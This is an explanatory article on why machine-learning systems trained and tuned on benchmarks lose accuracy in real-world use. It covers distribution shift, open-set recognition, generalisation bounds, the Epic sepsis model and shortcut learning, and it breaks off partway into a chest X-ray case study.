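# Why AI systems tuned on simple benchmarks fail in open-world use

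## What a benchmark score measures and what deployment changes

A benchmark is a fixed dataset or set of tasks, with a scoring rule, that developers use to compare AI systems. Deployment is the use of a system outside the test, on the inputs its developers built it to handle. Accuracy is often lower in deployment than on benchmarks, sometimes much lower. In *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained PE-518, a detector of AI-generated images. Its balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracy on AI images and its accuracy on genuine photographs, which would be 50% for random guessing) averaged 95.00% on eight existing benchmarks but was 60.55% on pictures that had circulated online, many of them as supposed evidence of public events.

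PE-518 ranked first among the ten purely visual detectors on the older benchmarks but fourth on the circulating pictures. All ten scored lower on those pictures than their averages on the older benchmarks. Some general-purpose models that handle both text and images did better, with Gemini-3.8-Flash the best at 79.22%.

### How developers arrive at a score

Developers of a machine-learning system usually divide their labelled data into training, validation and test sets. Training adjusts the system's internal parameters to fit the training set. The developers then compare versions of the system on the validation set and keep the best one. They hold back the test set until the end and publish the system's score on it.

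Many of the choices developers make on the validation set concern hyperparameters, which are settings that a person picks and training does not change. *Model Selection*, a set of Princeton University course notes, describes them as tunable "knobs". Examples include the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, and input size. Yu and colleagues trained the same detector on images 336 pixels wide and on images 518 pixels wide. The larger size raised the average on the older benchmarks from 92.34% to 95.00% and the score on circulating pictures from 55.94% to 60.55%, which was still more than 34 points below the benchmark average.

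Preprocessing is every step that turns raw data into model inputs, such as scaling numbers, encoding categories, resizing images or filtering out bad records. It can change a score as much as switching models does. Yu and colleagues tested each model on 126 AI images embedded in posts or collages, once using the whole file and once using a crop of the picture alone. On average, cropping raised the visual detectors' detection rate by 5.00 percentage points and lowered the general-purpose models' rate by 12.80 points. The general-purpose models had been relying on watermarks and captions. On the 12 posts where the crop removed both a sign of AI generation and the text of the claim, their average detection rate fell by 44.79 points.

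Most developers pick the test set at random from the same pool as the training set. This lets them detect a system that has merely memorised its training examples, but not one that depends on peculiarities of the pool, because those peculiarities appear in both sets. If all the scans in a medical dataset come from one hospital, for example, the training and test scans share a scanner, a local population and the habits of the radiologists who labelled them. The test accuracy is then an estimate of accuracy at that hospital during the period when the scans were taken.

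*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions under which a test score estimates performance on new data. The test data must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them. The cases must be drawn independently from a single probability distribution (i.i.d.), and there must be enough of them. The estimate then holds for further cases from that same distribution. Extending it to cases from anywhere else takes an extra assumption, and the score is not evidence for that assumption.

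### Precision, recall and F1

A single accuracy figure also doesn't show which kind of mistake a system makes. The rates Yu and colleagues give for PE-518 imply the following counts.

| | Detector answers "AI" | Detector answers "real" |
|---|---|---|
| 600 AI images | 137 | 463 |
| 638 photographs | 11 | 627 |

Recall is the share of true cases that the system catches, here 137 of 600, or 22.8%. Precision is the share of alarms that are right. PE-518 raised 148 alarms and 137 were right, so its precision was 92.6%. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

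$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.926 \times 0.228}{0.926 + 0.228} \approx 0.366$$

The ordinary average of precision and recall would be about 58%. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two, so researchers use it when a system can raise one by lowering the other. PE-518 was nearly always right when it raised an alarm, but it missed more than three quarters of the fakes. A picture editor worried about wrongly accusing photographers might accept that, but a fact-checker looking for fabrications could not. Precision also depends on the mix of real and fake cases. The collectors chose a nearly even mix here, and the same detector would have lower precision where fakes are scarce.

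### Benchmark risk and deployment risk

A little notation makes the gap exact. Let $f$ stand for the finished system, $x$ for an input and $y$ for its correct label. The loss $\ell(f(x), y)$ is the penalty for answering $f(x)$ when the truth is $y$; in the simplest case it is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. On a test set of $n$ cases the system's error is the average loss:

$$\hat{R}_B(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

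Freiesleben and Zezulka call this the empirical error, and they separate it from the expected error, the average loss over an unlimited supply of cases from the same distribution. Write $P_B$ for the distribution behind the benchmark and $P_D$ for the distribution of cases in deployment. There are then two expected errors:

$$R_B(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_B}[\ell(f(x), y)], \qquad R_D(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_D}[\ell(f(x), y)]$$

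The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means "the average of", and its subscript shows where the cases come from. $R_B(f)$, the benchmark risk, is the average loss of $f$ on cases like those in the benchmark. $R_D(f)$, the deployment risk, is the average loss of the same $f$ on the cases its users bring to it. The benchmark-to-deployment gap is $R_D(f) - R_B(f)$, so a positive gap means the system does worse in use. With the simplest loss, risk is one minus accuracy, and the gap equals benchmark accuracy minus deployment accuracy.

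What a disappointed user notices is the distance between deployment risk and the published test error, and that distance has two parts:

$$R_D(f) - \hat{R}_B(f) = [R_D(f) - R_B(f)] + [R_B(f) - \hat{R}_B(f)]$$

The right-hand bracket is sampling error. If nobody used the test cases to choose $f$, it shrinks as the test set grows. For a system with a true error of 5%, the standard error on 10,000 independent cases is about 0.2 percentage points. The left-hand bracket does not depend on $n$, so a developer could test on ten million more images from the same source, estimate $R_B$ to several decimal places, and learn nothing about $R_D$.

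Nobody can compute $R_D$ exactly either. Researchers estimate it from a second dataset collected closer to real use, which has its own biases. Yu and colleagues could include only AI images whose fabrication some source had documented, so their sample favours traceable cases. Chance does not explain PE-518's fall, since the standard error of its recall on 600 AI images is under two points. Skewed selection might explain part of the fall.

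*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the workload of an actual service. It tested detectors on video, audio and images that people had flagged as possible fakes in 2024, either on social media or by submitting them to the detection platform TrueMedia.org. It measured AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen genuine item; guessing gives 0.5. The AUC of open-source detectors was 50% lower on video, 48% lower on audio and 45% lower on images than on the datasets their developers had used to test them. People often submitted items they could not judge by eye, so this sample is harder than an ordinary social media feed. But such a platform receives hard items, so for that use the difficulty belongs in $P_D$. Trained labellers disagreed on fewer than one in ten items, and Chandra and colleagues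 infer that a detector should be able to reach 90% accuracy.

### Why fields settle on one or two datasets

If benchmark risk refers to a single distribution, an obvious precaution is to test on many, but researchers mostly do not. *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026), a survey of 204 papers on educational data, found averages of 1.24 to 1.48 datasets per paper across conferences, and 67.4% of the datasets had already appeared elsewhere. In neuromorphic computing, which models chips and sensors on the nervous system, *LAND* (2026) found a median of almost exactly one dataset cited per paper. Both fields are small, but across machine learning as a whole, *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) catalogued 49,008 uses of datasets in 26,691 papers, or roughly 1.8 per paper.

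Koch and colleagues also measured how unevenly researchers use the datasets available for a task, using the Gini coefficient that economists apply to incomes. It is 0 if the papers on a task use all its datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one. By 2020 the median across tasks was 0.60, close to South Africa's 0.63 for income inequality. Concentration had risen since 2015, though less clearly in language processing. In most tasks, more than half of the papers used datasets that other researchers had created for a different task.

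The oldest reason for using shared benchmarks is that they make methods comparable. By the late 1980s DARPA, the American defence research agency, had funded decades of ambitious promises about machine translation and vision, and it wanted to know whether the technology was improving. As Freiesleben and Zezulka recount, it adopted what became known as the Common Task Framework, which combined a concrete problem, public data for building systems, and unseen data for scoring them. Researchers can settle which of two methods is better only by running both on the same data, so each new paper has a reason to reuse the previous paper's dataset.

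Cost is another reason to share benchmarks. Collecting and labelling data takes time and money, and Koch and colleagues point out that a shared dataset lets a rich institution bear that expense for everyone. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies, notes that once a benchmark exists, developers can run it cheaply and often.

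Benchmarks also become standards out of habit. Eriksson and colleagues observe that researchers often publish a new benchmark alongside a new model, and that if the model becomes popular, people cite the benchmark too, whether or not anyone meant it as a standard. Reviewers recognise the name, and a good result on a familiar dataset makes a paper look legitimate.

Researchers choose benchmark datasets for comparability, cost and habit, none of which depends on how closely the data resemble deployment. *Identifying the Context Shift between Test Benchmarks and Production Data* distinguishes two traditional uses of benchmarks, comparing methods and standing in for the real world. Datasets chosen for these reasons are suited to the first use, and can serve it well while serving the second badly. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Moritz Hardt of the Max Planck Institute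 for Intelligent Systems defends benchmarks because rankings often carry over to new data even though scores do not. Practitioners seem to use scores in a similarly limited way. For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in American research, industry and policy, and found that a low score can stop a deployment but a high score does not guarantee one.

### Closed worlds and open worlds

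The phrase "closed world" comes from logic and database theory, where the closed-world assumption is that any statement missing from the records is false. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson made it a standard term in computer security with *Outside the Closed World* (2010), a paper on detecting attacks in network traffic. They asked why working intrusion detectors rarely used machine learning when it had succeeded in other fields. Part of their answer was that learning methods are good at recognising more of what they have already seen, whereas an anomaly detector is meant to find new kinds of attack. Training on normal traffic and treating everything else as hostile works only if the training data cover everything normal, and real networks keep producing new kinds of harmless traffic.

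In computer vision the same worry took the form of a question about classes. Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, observed that nearly all experiments until then had been "closed set": every class in the test was one that the system had trained on. In open-set recognition, unknown classes can arrive at test time. They proposed a measure of how open a problem is:

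$$\text{openness} = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{2 \times \text{training classes}}{\text{testing classes} + \text{target classes}}}$$

Target classes are the classes the system has to identify. With 10 training classes, 10 target classes and 10 test classes, openness is 0. If the test has 90 classes while the training and target classes stay at 10 each, openness is $1 - \sqrt{20/100}$, or about 55%.

An open-set problem calls for a different kind of classifier. A common type divides the space of possible inputs with a flat boundary, for example with dogs on one side and birds and frogs on the other. The dog side has no outer limit, so a raccoon that falls there is labelled "dog" even if it is far from every training example. Scheirer and colleagues therefore train the classifier to minimise both ordinary error and the fraction of the positively labelled space that lies far from known examples. They also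 require that the classifier be able to reject an input as unknown.

Leaving that option out increases deployment risk. Let $u$ be the share of inputs that belong to classes absent from training. A classifier that must choose a known class gets all of these inputs wrong, so its deployment risk is $R_D = (1-u)R_{\text{known}} + u$, where $R_{\text{known}}$ is its error on known classes. If that error is 2% and one input in ten comes from an unknown class, $R_D$ is 11.8%, and further training on the known classes cannot bring it below 10%.

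Both terms have since widened. A closed world is now any setting whose inputs, classes and conditions are all fixed in advance, and an open world is one where new ones can appear. Some vision researchers also require an open-world system to collect the unknown inputs, have people label them, and learn them as new classes.

### What grows on leaving a simple benchmark

MNIST, a collection of small grayscale images of handwritten digits, is one of the simplest benchmarks. It has ten classes and one kind of input, and the best methods reach about 99.87% accuracy. When a system moves from a benchmark like this to deployment, four things tend to increase, and each lowers scores in a different way.

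One difference between a benchmark and deployment is the number of features, the input variables that a model receives. A benchmark table may have a dozen columns, while a hospital's records may have thousands. Each added column requires preprocessing decisions and may contain information that won't be available when the system is in use. Hyperparameters that suited the small table may not suit the large one.

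Deployment also makes the data more varied, adding new places, periods, people and sensors. This shifts $P_D$ away from $P_B$, so patterns that held in the benchmark can weaken or reverse.

A stricter test lowers the score even if the model and the world stay the same. A temporal split takes the test cases from a later period than the training cases, and a grouped split takes them from people, sites or machines that are absent from training. If a random split had put one patient's scans in both the training and test sets, part of the score came from recognizing that patient, and a grouped split removes that part. The earlier score was therefore too high as an estimate of how the system would perform on new patients.

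The set of possible classes can also grow, and inputs from unknown classes then put a floor on the error rate. More data from new hospitals will not lower that floor if the system cannot answer "none of these". A grouped split will not reveal the problem if every group contains only familiar diseases.

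## How changes in the data lower accuracy

A fixed model's risk can differ between the benchmark and deployment only if the benchmark distribution $P_B$ differs from the deployment distribution $P_D$. Any such difference is a distribution shift. Different kinds of shift lower accuracy by different amounts and need different fixes, so the first step in explaining a drop in accuracy is to identify which part of the distribution changed.

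### Covariate, label and concept shift

The joint distribution of an input $X$ and its label $Y$ factors in two ways:

$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y\mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X\mid Y)$$

$P(X)$ describes how common each input is, and $P(Y\mid X)$ describes how likely each label is for a given input. $P(Y)$ is the base rate of each class, and $P(X\mid Y)$ describes what members of a class look like.

In covariate shift, $P(X)$ changes while $P(Y\mid X)$ stays the same. (A covariate is an input variable.) *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a spam filter that is trained on existing users' mail and then used for a new user. The new user receives different mail, but people mostly agree on what counts as spam.

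In label shift, $P(Y)$ changes while $P(X\mid Y)$ stays the same. A clinic sees more flu in January than in July, but flu causes the same symptoms in both months.

In concept shift, $P(Y\mid X)$ changes, so the same input has a different correct answer, or different probabilities for its possible answers. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) mentions food stamps as an example. American states apply different eligibility rules, so a household that qualifies in one state might not qualify in another.

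These categories overlap. Suppose 80% of flu patients cough and 20% of other patients do. If 5% of all patients have flu, a coughing patient has a 17% chance of having it. If 30% have flu, the chance is 63%. This label shift therefore also changes $P(Y\mid X)$. Many studies sort shifts only into changes in $P(X)$ and changes in $P(Y\mid X)$, and this one falls partly under each.

### A worked example

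Suppose a model is 95% accurate on group A and 70% accurate on group B. The benchmark is 90% group A, so the model scores 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 70 = 92.5%. In deployment, only 40% of people belong to group A, and the score drops to 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 70 = 80%. The model's accuracy on each group is unchanged, but group B, which had little effect on the benchmark average, now makes up 60% of the people.

Now suppose the relation between inputs and labels also changes for group B, lowering accuracy there to 55%. Deployment accuracy is then 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 55 = 71%, a total loss of 21.5 points. The obvious way to divide this loss is to attribute 12.5 points to the new mix of people (92.5 to 80) and 9 points to the changed relation (80 to 71).

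But that division depends on the order of the steps. If the relation changes first, while B is still 10% of cases, accuracy falls from 92.5% to 91%, and the new mix then lowers it by another 20 points. Both calculations are correct. The 7.5 points they assign differently arise only when the two changes happen together.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, get around this by measuring the changed relation on a shared population $S$, made up mostly of inputs that are common in both places. If $p_B(x)$ and $p_D(x)$ are the densities of an input in the benchmark and in deployment, its density in $S$ is proportional to $p_B(x)\,p_D(x)/(p_B(x)+p_D(x))$. Write $r_B(x)$ for the model's average loss on input $x$ under the benchmark's labels and $r_D(x)$ for its average loss under deployment's. The gap is then a sum of three parts:

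$$R_D - R_B = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[r_B]-\mathbb{E}_B[r_B]}_{\text{more of the hard familiar inputs}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[r_D-r_B]}_{\text{changed relation}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_D[r_D]-\mathbb{E}_S[r_D]}_{\text{inputs rare or absent before}}$$

In the worked example, the shared population is 76% A and 24% B. On this population, the changed relation lowers accuracy by 3.5 points, which is between the two earlier answers.

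| Population on which the changed relation is measured | Share of B | Loss from the mix | Loss from the changed relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 10% | 20.0 points | 1.5 points |
| Shared population | 24% | 18.0 points | 3.5 points |
| Deployment | 60% | 12.5 points | 9.0 points |

A statement such as "most of the loss is concept shift" therefore needs to specify which population it refers to. Cai and colleagues tried other definitions of the shared population, and their qualitative conclusions changed little.

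Real inputs rarely fall into two neat groups, so one method trains a second classifier to tell benchmark inputs from deployment inputs and uses it to estimate the population they share. The method treats inputs that the classifier cannot place confidently as common to both, gives them more weight, and then averages the original model's losses.

Dividing a loss of accuracy by cause is useful because each cause has its own remedy. Cai and colleagues trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether a person had a job. Its accuracy was 70% in West Virginia but 61% in Maryland. They had created this shift deliberately by leaving out education, which affects employment and is higher in Maryland. Using their decomposition, they attributed much of the loss to a change in the relation between the inputs and employment. When they added education to the inputs and retrained the model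 on West Virginia data, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

Cai and colleagues also trained a model only on people aged 25 or under. It was 66% accurate on the general population, and the decomposition attributed most of the accuracy loss to inputs that were rare in training. Training on people of all ages raised accuracy to 73%. In a milder version, the training data had too many young people, and giving the older ones more weight raised accuracy from 69% to 80% without new data. The researchers knew the right diagnosis in all three cases because they had built the shifts themselves, so these cases test the method but don't show which shifts are common.

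### A bound on deployment error

The decomposition needs labelled cases from deployment. A developer would prefer to know the loss before launch, when only unlabelled inputs are available. The best-known theoretical result for that situation is a bound by Ben-David and colleagues. It applies to two-class problems and to every classifier $f$ in a chosen family $\mathcal{H}$, such as all linear classifiers. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

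$$R_D(f) \le R_B(f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\hat{d}_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} + 4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m)+\log(2/\delta)}{m}} + \lambda$$

- $R_B(f)$ is the benchmark risk.
- $\hat{d}_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ is the divergence between the two sets of inputs. Take any two classifiers in the family and compare how often they disagree on benchmark inputs with how often they disagree on deployment inputs. The divergence is twice the largest difference that any pair can produce, and estimating it takes no labels.
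- The square root allows for sampling error in that estimate, which uses $m$ unlabelled inputs from each side. The VC dimension $d$ measures the flexibility of the family: it is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way.
- $\lambda$ is the smallest total of benchmark error and deployment error that any single classifier in the family achieves.

The proof compares $f$ with the classifier that achieves $\lambda$. If both do well on the benchmark, they mostly agree there. The divergence limits how much more they can disagree in deployment, so if the divergence is small, $f$ still mostly agrees with a classifier that does well in deployment. If $\lambda$ is large, no classifier in the family does well both on the benchmark and in deployment, so a low benchmark error doesn't guarantee a low deployment error.

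Developers can rarely calculate the right-hand side. Calculating $\lambda$ requires labels from deployment, and a developer who had enough of those could measure $R_D$ directly. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, add that the divergence is intractable for neural networks because it requires a search over every pair of networks in the family. An incomplete search may underestimate the divergence, so its result can't be used to guarantee an upper bound.

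The sampling term is also large. A linear classifier with nine input features has $d=10$. With 100,000 unlabelled examples from each distribution and $\delta = 0.05$, the term adds 20 percentage points to the bound. With 999 features, $d = 1{,}000$ and the term adds 198 points, which makes the bound uninformative because no error rate can exceed 100%.

Breitholtz and Johansson surveyed 25 bounds of this general kind and found that none of the original papers had calculated its whole bound for a real problem. They calculated four themselves on digit images and chest X-rays, in favourable conditions where $P(Y\mid X)$ stayed fixed and every deployment input could also occur in training. All four exceeded 100%, so they were uninformative. Some became informative when the researchers used part of the training data to choose a starting point for the analysis. But even these bounds depend on $P(Y\mid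 X)$ staying fixed, which a developer may doubt and cannot verify from unlabelled data.

Theorists have since tightened the bound. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) replaces $\lambda$ with the distance between the correct labels in the benchmark and those in deployment. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that this distance has no definite value when deployment contains inputs that never occur in the benchmark, since those inputs have no benchmark label. They instead pair each deployment input with similar benchmark inputs and compare their labels. The result can be estimated, but only from labelled data, so it is a tool for diagnosis.

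*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) addresses a different weakness. The bound can be loose even when the data has not shifted. In that case, if the best classifier in the family has an error of 5%, then $R_B$ is 5%, $\lambda$ is 10%, and the bound permits 15%, three times the true figure. Stavropoulos changes the training objective so that the $R_B$ term drops out, which would lower the bound to about 10%. The $\lambda$ term remains, and estimating it still generally requires labels from deployment.

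Even if someone could calculate the bound, it would only give an upper limit on the deployment error. With a limit of 40%, the actual error could be 6% or 39%. The theory is more useful for explaining what must be true for a model to transfer. The training and deployment inputs must be similar in the ways that matter to the family of classifiers, and one classifier must be able to perform well on both.

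### Which kind of shift is most common

Ben-David and colleagues expected the correct labels to differ little between domains and concentrated on the inputs, as did much of the later work. WILDS, a benchmark released in 2021, collected datasets with shifts that arise in practice. One of its tasks is to classify land use from satellite images. The training images date from before 2013, while the test images date from 2016 or later and have a different mix of world regions. Models did significantly worse on the later images. Earlier work cited by Cai and colleagues found that specialised training methods gave no meaningful improvement over ordinary training.

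Cai and colleagues used their decomposition to find out why DANN, one of those methods, had failed. DANN trains a neural network so that its internal features look alike for old and new images, which should reduce the divergence in Ben-David's bound. It did reduce the loss due to differences in the features, but the relation between features and labels then differed more between the two periods, and the total loss was no smaller. This second difference affects a part of the bound that cannot be measured with unlabelled data.

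Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied the same decomposition to tabular data. Their testbed, WhyShift, uses five datasets of census and traffic records. They looked at 169 pairs of places or periods between which a model lost more than eight points of accuracy. In most pairs (the paper reports 80% in one place and 87.2% in another), more than half of the loss came from changes in $P(Y\mid X)$. That share varied across the seven settings they examined most closely.

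| Prediction task | Trained on → used on | Accuracy lost | Share due to changes in $P(Y\mid X)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% |
| Residential mobility | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 points | 82% |
| Taxi trips | New York City → Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 points | 62% |
| Road accidents | California → Oregon | 21.6 points | 60% |
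| Public health insurance | 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% |
| Income | Mostly younger → mostly older Californians | 11.2 points | 0% |

Liu and colleagues found so few natural cases in which changes in $P(X)$ dominated that they created the last shift themselves by resampling people by age. The table's only natural case of this kind is the change over time.

One explanation is that tables leave out information that affects the right label. A photograph usually contains what a person needs to label it, so its right label is fairly stable. A census record contains age, occupation and education but not the state of the local economy, which also affects income. Between California and Puerto Rico, the relation between a person's record and the chance of earning over $50,000 changed most for college-educated people in jobs such as management, business and education.

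Popular tabular benchmarks had shown little sign of concept shift. Liu and colleagues trained models on the largest demographic group in each of five benchmarks (white men, for example) and tested them on the smallest (non-white women, for example). The models' error on the smaller group was only slightly higher than the lowest error a model of the same type could reach on that group, so one model could serve both groups fairly well. Researchers who tested their methods only on these benchmarks would have had little chance to see concept shift.

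The WhyShift percentages describe only pairs that had already lost at least eight points, and Liu and colleagues selected the settings in the table to cover a wide range of concept shifts, so the percentages don't estimate how often concept shift occurs in tabular data generally. Changes in $P(Y\mid X)$ were still the most common kind of shift in the August 2025 revision of *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, which enlarged the testbed to eight datasets and 172 pairs. Tests that hold out whole groups also often show failures, though they don't identify the kind of shift. For instance, *Limited Structural Reliability in Public Educational Prediction Benchmarks* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) reports failures in three of the six education datasets that could be tested this way.

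### Hidden confounders

A missing variable can change $P(Y\mid X)$ even if nothing about individual people has changed. Suppose that among people of the same age and sex, 70% of graduates have jobs and 40% of non-graduates do, in every state. A model uses age and sex but not education. In a state where 20% of these people are graduates, 46% have jobs, so the best guess is "not employed". In a state where half are graduates, 55% have jobs, so the best guess is "employed". The West Virginia model had this problem.

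Reddy and colleagues argue that such cases are the norm. They focus on hidden confounders, which are unrecorded variables $U$ that affect both the inputs and the label. When $P(U)$ differs between places, $P(X)$, $P(Y)$, $P(X\mid Y)$ and $P(Y\mid X)$ can all change at once. The assumption behind methods designed for pure covariate shift or pure label shift is then wrong. In one of their simulations, $Y$ rose with $X$ within every environment, but environments with higher $X$ had lower $Y$ because of $U$. A regression on the pooled data therefore gave a negative slope.

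They estimated the size of each kind of shift, in units of information, in eight real-world tabular datasets and reported that all eight contained every kind. But the estimates are inconsistent. Covariate shift plus concept shift should equal label shift plus the shift in $P(X\mid Y)$, because both sums measure how much the inputs and label together reveal about the environment. For hospital readmission, the first sum is 2.13 and the second is 0.18. The concept-shift figure of 2.03 must be wrong, because a yes-or-no label such as readmission carries at most one bit. Six of the other datasets have the same problem.

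Adding inputs gives better evidence of hidden confounders. If they are at work, extra variables should help by standing in for them, even when those variables do not cause the outcome. Reddy and colleagues trained XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, first on only the variables that clearly cause the outcome and then on all available variables. Average accuracy in new environments rose from 69.92% to 77.00%. But accuracy in familiar environments also rose, from 81.24% to 85.22%, so the extra variables might have helped simply by carrying more information about each person.

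Almost any concept shift can be attributed to a hidden confounder if the term is defined broadly enough. For example, if two states have different eligibility rules for food stamps, one can call "state policy" a hidden variable. This explanation is more useful when someone can name the variable and record it, as Cai and colleagues did with education. A changed rule or a new definition of the label may instead require new labels from the new place.

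### The Epic sepsis model

Some of the best-documented cases of models losing accuracy at new sites come from hospitals. (X-ray models can also fail in a new hospital because they have learned to recognise the old one.) In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its organs. Early treatment saves lives. The model is a regression with fixed coefficients, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

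In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published an external validation from Michigan, a test of the finished model on patients outside the developer's own data. The model's AUC was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, according to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*. Recall was 33% and precision 12%, or about seven false alarms for each correct one. Cai and colleagues describe the result as "substantially worse" than the vendor's claims. Across several external validations, the AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

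Differences between hospitals probably explain only part of this. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) also blame using antibiotics as an input and defining the outcome with nonclinical labels. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a score that rises afterwards gives little warning. And if the developer and the outside testers define sepsis differently, their accuracy figures can differ even on identical patients.

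Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses decision trees and a clinical definition of sepsis, and each hospital system can tune it on data from its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it at four health systems on 227,091 hospital encounters between 2023 and 2025, of which 3.3% met the criteria for sepsis. They used scores that the new version had produced in live operation, while the old version ran silently alongside it and scored the same patients.

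The new version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Epic's internal tests of the new version had given 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the developer's figures were close to what outsiders found. The comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from local tuning, because the algorithm and the definition of sepsis had also changed. It also doesn't test moving a fixed model to a new hospital, since all four systems had tuned their copies, though the results still differed between them.

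| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alarm threshold for 60% recall (score out of 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Precision at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

A threshold chosen at one system would have worked poorly at another. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. An earlier review, *Transforming sepsis management*, listed unclear thresholds among the main limitations of Epic's model.

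The table also shows how label shift affects precision. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but its precision was lower than Oregon's because sepsis was much rarer at MetroHealth. If sepsis had been as common there as in Oregon, and MetroHealth's recall and rate of false alarms among patients without sepsis had stayed the same, its precision would have been about 50% instead of 20%.

These figures leave out patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour, before a blood count was available. Such patients made up 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1% at Michigan, so the model's coverage of all sepsis cases was below 60% at both sites, by different amounts. Wong and colleagues recommend that every institution validate the model locally. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

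## Shortcuts and underspecification: equal scores, different behaviour

A shift in the data lowers a model's accuracy only if the model relies on something the shift changes. Two models with the same benchmark score can therefore lose very different amounts of accuracy when used at the same new hospital. Developers can't tell from the score which patterns a model relies on, and ordinary training gives them little control over this.

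### Why training rewards any predictive pattern

Training minimises a loss that depends only on the model's answers and the labels. A pattern that improves the answers therefore lowers the loss by the same amount whether it is a sign of disease or a mark that one hospital prints in the corner of its scans.

Suppose a model receives two yes-or-no cues. One is the intended feature, such as a cloudy patch on the lung, and it agrees with the correct label 85% of the time in both the benchmark and deployment. The other is a shortcut, such as the type of scanner, and it agrees with the label 95% of the time in the benchmark but only 50% in deployment, no better than chance.

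| Rule | Benchmark accuracy | Deployment accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the shortcut | 95% | 50% |
| Follow the intended feature | 85% | 85% |
| Advantage of the shortcut | +10 points | −35 points |

Suppose a model has access to both cues, the two classes are equally common, and the cues make their mistakes independently. The cues then disagree in 18.5% of benchmark cases. The shortcut is right in 14.25% of cases and the intended feature in 4.25%, so the most accurate rule follows the shortcut in every disagreement. In effect, it ignores the intended feature instead of combining the two cues.

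Collecting more benchmark data wouldn't change this, because it would only make the 95% and 85% estimates more precise. The intended feature would become the better predictor if more than 22% of the training data came from deployment conditions.

### Shortcut learning

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups many failures of this kind under the name "shortcut learning". It defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions, such as real-world use. Both shortcuts and the intended rule can pass a test on randomly held-out data, but only the intended rule also works on out-of-distribution data.

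Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated this with a small network that learned to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules separate the two classes: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All of these rules pass a random test set, so the test can't show which one the network learned. The network had learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers put the objects in other places.

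Image classifiers also rely on shortcuts. Networks that recognise cows on grass can miss a cow on a beach, and a standard network labels a picture of a cat as an elephant if the cat has the texture of elephant skin. Geirhos and colleagues argue that larger datasets don't remove the opportunities for shortcuts, partly because many shortcuts reflect real regularities, such as cows usually standing on grass. Others come from how people built the dataset. In intrusion-detection data, for example, a model can recognise simulated attacks by the port numbers they use.

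### Chest X-rays

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They trained a model on scans from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital, then tested it on new patients from both and on patients from Indiana University's network. Its AUC was 0.931 on the pooled NIH and Mount Sinai patients and 0.815 on the Indiana patients.

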